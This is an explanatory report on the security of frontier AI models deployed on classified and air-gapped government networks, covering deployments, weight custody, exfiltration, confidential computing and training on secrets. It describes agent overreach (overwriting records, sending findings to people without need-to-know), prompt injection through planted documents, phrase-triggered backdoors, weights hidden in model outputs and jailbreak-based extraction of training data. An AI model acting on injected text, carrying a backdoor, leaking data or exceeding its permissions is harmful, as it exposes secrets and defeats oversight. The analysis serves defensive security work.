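# Security risks of running frontier AI models inside classified and air-gapped networks

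## What is a classified network, and which AI models now run on one?

A classified network is one that a government has approved to store and process official secrets up to a stated level. Most have no internet connection, or only a narrow and heavily filtered one. Since 2024 the United States in particular has been installing frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, on these networks. Intelligence analysts, military planners and nuclear weapons scientists use them to summarise documents, write code and answer questions. The models therefore process information that foreign governments spend heavily to obtain, and newer designs also let them act on it through software tools.

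### Secrets, clearances and boundaries

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sorts US secrets by the harm their disclosure could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. A person who wants access needs a clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and must sign a nondisclosure agreement. They must also need the information for their work, a rule known as need-to-know, so a Secret clearance does not entitle its holder to read everything on a Secret network.

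The networks follow the same levels. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) runs a worldwide Secret network called SIPRNet, and the intelligence agencies share a Top Secret one called JWICS. Administrators divide each network into enclaves, which each have a single security policy, boundary and responsible authority. Two offices that both work at the Secret level may therefore be unable to open each other's files.

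Data still has to move between classification levels. An analyst wants news reports, commercial satellite images and software updates from the low side, the less classified of two networks, and sometimes has to send a sanitised summary back down from the high side. The data passes through a cross-domain solution, an approved device or service that filters and transfers data between networks of different classification. It typically checks that a file moving up is of a permitted type, scans it for malware and removes active content such as macros. To prevent leaks, it checks files moving down for classification markings and forbidden terms, and often a person must review them before release. Some of these devices are data diodes, which let a signal pass in only one direction. Where no such device exists, someone carries the data between networks on a disc.

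A system is air-gapped if it has no network connection to the internet or other less trusted networks. A Secret network with a cross-domain solution is therefore not strictly air-gapped, although people often call it that.

The Pentagon has a separate scale of Impact Levels for cloud computing. Impact Level 5 (IL5) covers sensitive but unclassified information, and Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers data up to Secret. The term IL7 is used more loosely. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes it as a "semi-official" term for the most highly classified systems, while Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* describes it as supporting "highly restricted data". These labels apply to the hosting environment and don't indicate which models run in it. Google's isolated cloud gained its IL6 authorisation in May 2025, according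 to Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips*, but in 2026 the company was still negotiating to put its Gemini model into classified settings.

Before a system may handle secrets, specialists must choose and test its security controls, and a named official must then sign an authorization to operate (ATO). By signing, the official accepts the remaining risk on the government's behalf. The process leading to this signature is commonly called accreditation.

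### Weights, tools and the analyst's agent

An AI model consists of its weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough suitable hardware can run it. Putting a model on an isolated network requires copying the weights onto computers inside that network. Developers also surround their models with a safety stack of filters, classifiers and monitors that check inputs and outputs. These are separate programs, so a copy of the weights does not automatically include them.

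A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as file search, code execution or email. Suppose an analyst on a Secret network asks whether a foreign shipyard has changed its pattern of deliveries. A controlling program passes her question to the model, with a list of the available tools. The model requests a search of the file store for certain terms, and the program runs the search and returns the results. The model then writes a short script to compare delivery dates, and the program runs that too. After several such rounds, the model drafts a message to one of the analyst's colleagues in another office, with its findings attached.

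At each step, the model's text becomes an action on a real system, and what that action can reach depends on the account the controlling program uses. An agent using the analyst's own account can open what she can open, but one using a shared service account with wider rights may find files she has no need to know about and quote them in the draft. Searching, running code and sending messages are also separate powers. An agent that can only search cannot delete a database, though it may still show a secret to the wrong person. One that drafts messages without sending them gives the analyst a chance to catch mistakes.

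### From isolated chatbots to eight agreements

It is hard to establish how close real deployments have come to this example, because the public evidence consists of company announcements, remarks by officials and reports from journalists with unnamed sources. That evidence is also becoming scarcer. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that in November 2026 the Pentagon's AI office, newly renamed the Super Intelligence Office, listed only two leaders on its website. Spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's flagship AI platform for command and intelligence work, which the software company Palantir built. No outsider has inspected any of the running systems described below and published the result.

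Several companies have claimed to be the first to run a large language model on a classified or isolated network. In May 2023 Scale AI (2023) said it was deploying the first one on a classified network, for the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. A year later Microsoft put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies, and a company executive called it the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. Manson (2024) reports in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* that the work took 18 months and that about 10,000 people could in theory get access. The model was static, so it could read files but not learn from them, which Microsoft said would stop it from absorbing secrets from one user and revealing them later. When the service went live in early May 2024, it still had to be tested and accredited by the intelligence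 community before it could be used for work.

In November 2024, Palantir announced that customers could use Anthropic's Claude in its IL6 environment, hosted on Amazon Web Services. Claude was the first frontier model from a leading developer on the Pentagon's own classified networks. Scientific American described it as the first large language model inside classified systems "by public accounts", which is too broad given what Scale AI and Microsoft had already announced. The same month, DefenseScoop (2024) reported that officials were using Defense Llama, Scale AI's adaptation of Meta's openly available Llama 3, in multiple classified environments. As late as February 2026, Claude was the only model available in the military's most sensitive systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). That claim also holds only for frontier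 models from leading developers, since the Army's CamoGPT tool can process classified information on SIPRNet, as SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* notes.

The best documented installation belongs to the Department of Energy. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August 2025 that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was running on its Venado supercomputer on a classified network. Researchers from three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine for work that includes studying how plutonium ages. An OpenAI representative had delivered the model's weights in May, in locked metal briefcases and with armed security, according to Keating (2026) in the Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which van der Weij excerpts. Keating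 writes that scientists first used the model for general research, before Venado moved to the secure network in August.

The largest figures for the Pentagon's use of AI come from GenAI.mil, a web portal approved for IL5, and so for unclassified work only, which means they are not evidence about classified networks. The portal opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million people had used it and had deployed "hundreds of thousands of agents", according to the War Department, the current administration's name for the Pentagon. ChatGPT and Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, joined the portal on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials intend to extend GenAI.mil to the classified levels, IL6 and IL7.

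More companies agreed to supply AI for classified networks in the first months of 2026, while the Pentagon was falling out with Anthropic over limits on military use and ordering its models removed. xAI signed in February. OpenAI followed within hours of the government's formal move against Anthropic, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, and Google signed in April, as eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) reports. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI at IL6 and IL7: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of these companies develop models, while others mainly supply cloud services. The announcement didn't say when any model would become available, and a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies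 were already on contract while others were still settling the details. When DefenseScoop published *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, it was unclear whether all eight were authorised to operate on classified networks.

The strongest evidence of which models have gone live since then comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the migration. On 10 September 2026 he told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved off Claude and that all the Maven work had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than either. If so, the Pentagon is now using models from OpenAI and xAI for classified work. Michael gave no number of users, sites or model versions, and he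 only forecast that the rest of the work would move by the end of September. The agreements for Gemini and for the models of NVIDIA and Reflection are public, but there are no comparable public remarks about their classified use.

Outside the United States, most of what is known concerns platforms and prototypes. The British Ministry of Defence chose Google in September 2025 to supply an isolated cloud. NATO bought a version of Maven the same year and later ordered an air-gapped Google cloud for its analysis and training centre in Poland. In March 2025 *The Guardian*, with the magazines *+972* and *Local Call*, reported that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, had trained its own language model on intercepted Palestinian communications. It was unclear whether analysts were using it. Reuters, citing an academic paper, reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese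 military had adapted a Llama model for intelligence work. Because these governments publish less than Washington does, the available evidence does not establish whether a frontier model runs on a British, NATO, Israeli or Chinese classified network.

### How much of this is agents?

Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude's classified deployment in March 2026 was closer to a chatbot than to a free-roaming agent. It ran on top of existing software in tightly controlled parts of the network and had no connection to weapons. However, Axios reported that the US military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

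Official plans go further. Google's agents for the Pentagon were to start on unclassified networks, "and then we'll get to classified and top secret", Michael said in Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). In Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described AI "coworkers" inside analysts' software that would help with basic tasks, with officers eventually running teams of agents. His description closely matches this report's running example. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of tools that will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders targeting options "within seconds". All three were statements of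 intent, and none shows an agent at work on a classified network.

The word "agent" covers very different tools. In September, while the Pentagon was counting hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, one official told Vincent that the portal offered no programming interface or inbox access, and that "I can't build agents." Both can be true if most of the counted agents are chatbots with saved instructions for a routine task. Such an agent is far less risky than one that can run code.

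Army Cyber Command, which operates and defends the Army's networks, has gone furthest in public. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, initially nearly a dozen people under a colonel, to build agents for particular jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that by October the task force had mapped out a complete Cyber Protection Team made up of agents. The agents start in a sandbox, a closed test environment, where human operators check their work and retrain them, and over time the operators let them into the Army's part of the Pentagon's information network. That network has both classified and unclassified parts, and the commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, did not say which part the agents had entered.

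Eubank said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point" and that the command treats each one like a human operator with limited permissions. This is a rare statement about agents on a live military network from the person responsible for them, but it is hard to evaluate because Eubank did not say what would count as straying, how many agents were running or for how long. The command plans to reduce the guardrails step by step as the agents improve.

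### What an air gap stops, and what it leaves open

An air gap removes the usual route of attack, the internet. Attackers cannot use stolen passwords or unpatched flaws without another way in. An air gap also cuts the connection between a model and its maker. With a commercial cloud service, each question goes to the provider's computers, where the provider can see it. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, bases much of its case for air-gapped AI on this exposure and cites the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT.

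They also count prompt injection among the dangers of cloud models. Prompt injection is text in material a model reads that the model obeys as if it were an instruction from its user. Isolation helps much less against this danger, because the hostile text arrives inside documents, and intelligence agencies collect documents from their adversaries. If such a document passes through the cross-domain filter, the analyst's agent will read it on the high side just as it would have on the low side. The air gap does limit the damage, since the agent cannot send anything directly to the attacker.

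Removable media are the oldest way across an air gap. In 2008 somebody put an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The worm on it, which researchers later named agent.btz, spread undetected through unclassified and classified systems of US Central Command. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, confirmed the episode in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 and blamed a foreign intelligence agency. The worm copied itself to every drive plugged into an infected machine. The security company Kaspersky later found that it also saved a file of information about the machine to the drive, so the drives that spread the worm could in principle also carry data out. Lynn wrote that an adversary could have used the worm to take files, but he did not say that any were taken. The Pentagon banned flash drives for more than a year, and the clean-up took about 14 months.

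Stuxnet shows that an attacker may not need a connection out of an isolated network to do damage inside it. Security researchers discovered this worm in 2010, after it had reached the isolated control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. Symantec's engineers traced its spread to infections at five organisations in Iran, which other researchers identified as industrial contractors. From there it could travel on flash drives. Following instructions it already carried, it changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges while showing operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of them. The plant was not running an AI model, and Stuxnet followed a fixed script rather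 than choosing its steps as an AI agent does. But isolated networks that run AI models can also be reached through suppliers, and a program inside one can do damage without outside contact.

People with legitimate access can take data out of a classified network. In 2010 the US Army analyst Chelsea Manning copied hundreds of thousands of files from classified networks and gave them to WikiLeaks. With AI systems, administrators can be as much of a risk as users. Anand Kashyap, writing for Federal News Network, points out that an administrator with a console login can often read whatever a model is processing, because the data is unencrypted in memory during computation. Kashyap runs Fortanix, which sells protection against this, but he is right about ordinary servers, where disk and network encryption do not protect data in use.

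The last weakness comes from isolation itself. A vendor can repair a connected service within hours of learning of a flaw. On an isolated network, somebody must import the repair, test it and get it approved, and until then anyone already inside can exploit the flaw. Kahn told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office inside the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". A source close to Palantir told the magazine that swapping one model for another was simple, though a replacement still needs security approval before it can run on a classified system. The same delay affects the safety stack. When outside researchers find a new way to trick a model, the filters on the public version may improve long before those around the isolated copy.

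The following table applies these routes to the analyst's agent.

| Who could cause harm | Route | What it might look like | What the air gap does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence service | Infected media, planted documents, a recruited employee | An imported report contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them while searching files | Blocks direct remote access, but not imported material | agent.btz on classified networks in 2008; for hijacked agents, inference from outside |
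| Human insider | A valid account or an administrator's console | A cleared user has the agent gather in an hour what would take weeks by hand | Very little | Manning's copying from classified networks; for misuse of agents, inference |
| Supplier | Weights, software, updates or hardware altered before delivery | The model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in a file | Blocks later remote commands, but not a fault already delivered | Stuxnet's route through contractors; for models, inference from research outside |
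| The agent itself | Mistakes, or overreach in pursuit of its task, using tools it may legitimately call | It overwrites records, or sends findings to someone with no need to know | Confines direct effects to the network, but does not protect the files on it | Tests and incidents outside; from military networks, only the Army's statement that its agents have not strayed |

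## Who holds the model's weights, and what happens if they are trained on secrets?

When a government installs a commercial model inside an enclave, the developer's weights and the government's documents and questions end up on the same computers. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on rented hardware without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. The government worries that its documents and questions will reach the developer, or cleared staff with no need to know. Neither can protect its secrets alone, because the developer's staff may need an escort to enter the building where the model runs, and officials cannot tell what the model will do by reading its weights.

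The developer's fear does not apply to a model it has already published, such as Meta's Llama 3, because anyone can download a copy. Both fears apply to closed models, and the public record shows little about how the parties divide the work of guarding these models. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's AI contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that one contract reflects OpenAI's deployment on a classified network, and that The Intercept had not yet received the equivalent documents for the other companies. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company provides security-cleared engineers to help the government, so some of the people near the weights answer to both OpenAI and the government.

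### The chain of custody

The best-documented handover is still OpenAI's delivery of o3 to Los Alamos. For the other steps, the public evidence consists of standards, several written for AI companies. These standards describe good practice, not what any classified site does.

Custody begins when the developer copies the weights out of its own systems. A dishonest employee, or an intruder using an employee's account, could make a second copy then. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI laboratories, calls for two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models. The developer should also encrypt the file during export and record the copy in a register with a unique number and the recipient's name.

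Next the developer computes a hash, a short number derived from every bit of the file, and signs it with a private key. Changing a single weight changes the hash. The receiving site recomputes the hash and checks the signature with a public key obtained by another route. This detects whether the file was swapped or altered on the way. A valid signature shows that the weights are the ones the developer signed, but they may already have been faulty by then.

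The file can then travel over an encrypted link or with a courier. A foreign intelligence service might record the traffic on the link and exploit a flaw in the encryption device, so Thiergart and colleagues want two devices in series from different manufacturers. A thief who robs the courier gets an encrypted drive, which is useless without the key. The key should therefore travel separately, and the case should have tamper-evident seals.

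At the enclave, an import station usually has to decrypt the file to check it, so it temporarily holds a readable copy. The station's administrator is the person best placed to steal that copy. Requiring administrators to work in pairs reduces the risk, as does wiping the station's storage after each import. The site can also refuse some older model formats, such as Python's pickle files, which can run code as they load, and use formats that hold only numbers instead. Scanning can confirm that the file has the expected structure, but it cannot show how the model will behave.

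Once the weights are encrypted on the site's disks, a thief also needs the key to use them. The site can keep the key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them, to protect it from an administrator who can read the disks. The site can also require two officers to release the key. Whoever controls the key decides whether the model can start, so the owners dispute who should control it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that national security staff depend on, so a developer is unlikely to keep the only key.

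To run the model, the server loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips called accelerators. A terabyte of weights is more than any one of today's chips can hold, so the server splits them across several chips that constantly exchange data. An administrator who controls the server could try to read the chips' memory, and someone in the room could tap the connections between them. The draft standard's defences are encrypted connections, memory that the server's processor cannot read, and accelerators that run only signed code.

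Every backup that includes the weights gives an attacker another copy to steal. RAND (2024) lists additional, less secure copies of the data among the ways around an organisation's main defences. These could include an engineer's forgotten test copy or nightly backup tapes without access restrictions. A site can keep one sealed delivery drive as its backup and exclude the weights from routine backups.

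The Pentagon is replacing Claude, so the disposal of old weights is now a practical concern. The progress estimate Vincent reported in September covers only the work that has moved. It doesn't show whether anyone has erased the old weights and their backups. Under government rules, a drive connected to a Secret system normally becomes Secret too, so the site cannot simply post it back to the developer. The site has to wipe or destroy the drive, and the National Security Agency's rules call for grinding solid-state drives into particles of two millimetres or less. The last opportunity for theft is on the way to the grinder, when a technician could pocket a drive. To guard against this, a witness checks serial numbers against the register, and the developer has to trust that person's signature.

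### How long it takes to steal a terabyte

Suppose the analyst's model has one trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and stores each in one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes a little over two hours over a link of 1 gigabit per second, and about three months at 1 megabit per second.

| What the thief wants | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
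|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| The whole model, compressed to half a byte per parameter | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| An adapter, a small file holding the changes from extra training | 1 GB | 8 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| A ten-page report in plain text | 20 KB | Under a millisecond | 0.16 seconds |

A limit on outgoing data can protect the weights without hurting ordinary users much. A model that writes 100 word fragments a second, at about four bytes each, sends its reader 3.2 kilobits per second, so a 1 megabit-per-second link could serve about 300 people at once. Thiergart and colleagues propose such a limit around the part of the network that holds the weights. They want hardware to enforce it, because a thief who had taken over the server could change a software setting. They note that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs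 that must leave. An agent that sends images or databases across the boundary would break that assumption. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought rate limits were very useful and cheap, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

The bottom row of the table matters more to the government than to the developer. A rate limit that makes copying out the weights take three months still lets a secret report through in a fraction of a second. Rate limits therefore protect the developer's weights but do almost nothing to protect the government's secrets, which depend on checks of what each message contains.

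A thief who controls the server could also hide the weights in the model's normal answers. A language model chooses each word partly at random, and the thief can use those choices as a code. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes fixing the random numbers in advance. A separate, trusted computer then runs the model again and looks for words that those numbers should not have produced. Small differences in arithmetic between runs still let the thief hide some data. In tests on an open model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the share of the traffic that could carry hidden data to below 0.5 per cent. For a one-terabyte model that sends out about a terabyte of answers a day, the paper estimates that the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The method does not help if the model itself has learned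 to give away its weights. On a classified network, the thief would also need an accomplice to receive the answers and carry them out.

These delays don't apply to someone who copies the model onto a portable drive. A fast one can copy a terabyte in under 20 minutes, and memory cards of that capacity are smaller than a postage stamp. Chelsea Manning carried files out on rewritable discs that held about 700 megabytes each, and would have needed more than 1,400 of them for this model. Limiting network links protects very little if the server has a working USB port, so a site also has to disable the ports, search people at the door and keep anyone from working alone with the machines.

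An attacker can train a new model on another model's answers until it acquires similar abilities, which is called distillation and does not require stealing the weights. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of doing this through millions of requests to American models. An air gap stops outsiders from sending such requests to the isolated copy, but it gives the developer little extra protection if a similar model is on sale to the public.

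### RAND's five levels, and progress towards the fifth

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Its authors interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security, and collected 38 ways of stealing weights. They sorted these into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
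- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, including air-gapped ones
- physical access
- the supply chain
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

Most of the attacks RAND identified had already occurred against real systems of some kind. RAND then defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop. Each level also requires all the measures from the levels below it.

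| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption and a log of access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Storage only on servers, keys in a management system, tracking of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
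| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output, protection of weights in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for Top Secret compartmented information, eight independent layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. A classified network supplies some of what SL5 needs, such as isolation, vetted staff and guarded rooms, but not the formally verified hardware and strict limits on who may provide software that RAND also lists. Ordinary accreditation for handling Secret files does not test how well a site resists the theft of a model.

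The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group with members from AI companies, data centre operators and government, formed in March 2025. It wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote its draft standard, assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion for a single operation. They concentrate on measures with long lead times, such as shielded buildings and new chips, and promise a later comparison between IL6 and SL5. Until that exists, an IL6 authorisation should not be read as a score on RAND's scale. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5 faster. The June 2026 memorandum gave agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include vetting company personnel and improving data centre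 security.

The companies still need to improve their own security considerably. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the *Financial Times* cited security reviews that put both companies at or just below level 3. If so, a foreign service that wants a standard commercial model would do better to attack the developer than a classified site. The classified site becomes the main target only when it holds something that exists nowhere else, such as a version of the model trained on secrets.

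### What confidential computing can prove

Confidential computing tries to protect weights and data while a processor is using them. The chip sets aside a trusted execution environment, a region isolated from the operating system and its administrators. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) explains that software alone cannot provide this protection, because whoever controls the layer beneath the software can bypass it.

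Remote attestation lets outsiders verify that the protected region is genuine. As the software loads, the chip computes hashes of it and signs them with a key that the manufacturer built in. A second computer, the verifier, checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. If both checks pass, a key server releases the decryption key for the weights, and only the protected region can use that key.

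This arrangement suits a system whose data and model have different owners. In a paper, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs treat the user's confidential data and the developer's confidential model as two aspects of the same design. The developer can require that its weights be unlocked only for software it has reviewed, while the government can check that this software has no function for copying an analyst's questions. On an isolated network, the verifier must also be inside the network. Somebody must import the manufacturers' certificates, the lists of revoked keys and the approved hashes, and the checks are only as current as the last import.

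The hardware has weaknesses that matter more when the host might steal the weights. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on the server's main processor for part of their isolation, and that commercial designs are not meant to protect against physical attacks. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix demonstrated a physical attack they named TEE.fail. They put a cheap device between a server's processor and its memory and recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD machines, including keys used for attestation. An attacker with an attestation key can forge the proof that a protected region is genuine. Guards and locked racks make it difficult for an outsider to get the physical access this attack requires, but they are less reassuring to a developer worried about the customer's own technicians, because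 the customer also employs the guards.

Attestation also covers only the parts placed inside the protected region. The analyst's agent, for example, might run its model there but its file search and message tool on ordinary servers. Forough and colleagues found no established framework for verifying all the parts of an agent together.

Even a perfect attestation establishes only that a particular file is running under particular software on a genuine chip. It does not show how the model behaves, so it cannot prove that the model is safe. A model with a backdoor will pass every time, because its hash is as stable as a sound model's. The hash also does not cover the documents that the agent reads as it works, which can change its behaviour from one hour to the next.

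### Training on classified data

So far the model's weights have been separate from the secrets, because an installed model reads documents without learning from them. In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review*, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing a plan for AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified data in secure environments, which would end this separation. According to The Decoder's account of the article, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need a clearance to see it. The Pentagon planned to test the models with unclassified data first.

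These reports describe a plan and do not show that the training has started. The Decoder also says this would be the first time anyone had built sensitive intelligence directly into AI models. That can be true only of the United States, given the earlier reports about the model that Israel's Unit 8200 trained on intercepted conversations.

Training adjusts the model's weights to make each next word in the training text more probable. This is meant to teach the model general patterns, such as how analysts write about air defences. But the best way to predict a distinctive name or phrase is often to store it in the weights. This is called memorisation, and an attack that recovers the stored text is called extraction.

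In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from OpenAI's GPT-2, including personal details that appeared in only one training document. They later found that memorisation increases with model size, the number of times a text is repeated in the training data and the length of the prompt. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and obtained more than 10,000 passages of its training data, mostly by telling it to repeat one word forever. ChatGPT's safety training had hidden the memorised text but had not removed it.

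More recent models can store whole books. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues recovered about 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced about 77 per cent without a bypass. GPT-4.1 produced only about 4 per cent before it refused to continue, so the amount recovered depends heavily on the model and its filters.

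A famous novel is an extreme case, because the internet contains many copies and quotations of it. An intelligence report may occur only once in the training data, but the name of a source or a weapon can recur in hundreds of reports, and developers often run a small specialised dataset through training several times. Capacity would not be an obstacle. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The estimate comes from small models, but if it held for a model with one trillion parameters, that model could store 450 gigabytes. A million pages of plain text take up about 2 gigabytes. All of these measurements come from public text outside classified networks, so they show that a model could memorise secrets but not how many it would memorise.

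A model trained on secrets can cause harm without being attacked, since it might include a memorised name in an ordinary answer. The Daily Perspective's *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026), a machine-written digest of the magazine's article, quotes Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who has worked on policy at Google and OpenAI. Mehta thinks a well-built system would carry very little risk of sending data back to OpenAI or onto the internet. His main worry is that a model could learn an operative's name and reveal it to a part of the department that should not have it. Such a leak differs from one through document search or shared memory because file permissions don't control access to information stored in the weights.

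Developers can train in a way that limits memorisation from the start. Differential privacy adds random noise to the training and caps the influence of each record. In its usual form, the guarantee compares two training sets, D and D′, that differ by a single record. For any set S of possible trained models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ.

When ε and δ are small, an observer can hardly tell from the finished model whether it was trained on the record. Google used the method for a model called VaultGemma in 2025 and detected no memorisation in its tests, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The guarantee applied to single passages of 1,024 word-fragments. It weakens for a fact that many passages repeat, and such facts may be the most sensitive ones for an intelligence agency.

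### When the weights themselves become secret

Under US Executive Order 13526, anyone who incorporates, paraphrases or restates classified information, or generates it in a new form, must carry its classification over to the new document. The order does not mention model weights. But if a user can extract a Secret sentence from a model by prompting it, it is hard to deny that the weights contain that sentence in another form. The cautious course is to give the tuned weights the highest classification found in their training data. Even weights tuned only on unclassified material might need to be classified, since the order allows officials to classify a compilation if it reveals something that the separate items do not.

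One argument for a less strict rule is that a model tuned on a million Secret pages to improve its handling of military abbreviations may have retained no secrets, and classifying it would keep it from people who could use it safely. But this is hard to prove, because testers can show that certain prompts extract nothing but cannot try every prompt, and a better attack may appear later. The June 2026 memorandum ordered a policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, with a classified annex, so officials may have settled the question without telling the public.

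If the tuned weights are classified, the developer can no longer take them back to its own data centres for repair or study. It would need a facility that the government has cleared to store material at that level, and staff with matching clearances, which excludes most foreign employees. Weights tuned on nuclear weapons designs would fall under the stricter rules of the Atomic Energy Act. The developer would still own the original model, and perhaps the techniques in the tuned one, but the government would control every copy of the tuned weights. Retiring the model would then require protecting the government's secrets as well as the company's property.

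An adapter makes the split between the two owners easier to see. It contains only the changes from the extra training, and the site combines it with the original weights to run the model. The developer can keep selling the original while the government locks the adapter away. But a one-gigabyte adapter crosses a 1-megabit-per-second link in 2.2 hours, so a rate limit designed for the whole model does little to protect it. A thief who already has the original weights, or can download them because the developer has published them, needs only the adapter to run the model trained on secrets.

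A tuned model also makes need-to-know harder to enforce inside the network. A file store can show an analyst one report and hide another, but a tuned model uses the same weights for everyone. To be safe, only people entitled to see all of its training data should be able to query it. An agency could train a separate model for each restricted group of users, but this would cost more and produce weaker models. The memorandum instead orders agencies to start sharing data and models across enclaves for tasks they have in common. A model trained in one office's enclave would carry that office's secrets into the others unless somebody had checked what it had memorised.

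### Why deletion is unreliable

When classified data turns up in the wrong place, an agency's routine is to find the file, wipe it and look for copies. This doesn't work on a model trained on the data, because training spreads the traces of a fact across many weights that also serve other purposes. If an allied service withdraws permission to use a report, or an agency learns that its model can name a source, the agency can delete the documents from its archive but has no way to remove the information cleanly from the model.

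Unlearning methods train a model further until it stops producing unwanted information, but much of that information tends to survive. In 2024 Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to a set of facts and then retrained the model on some of them. The model also recovered the others, reaching 88 per cent of its original accuracy on facts from its first training. The same year, Zhang and colleagues found that compressing the weights to four bits could reverse unlearning. Models that seemed to retain 21 per cent of the forgotten knowledge retained 83 per cent after compression. A site might routinely compress a model this way to fit it onto fewer chips.

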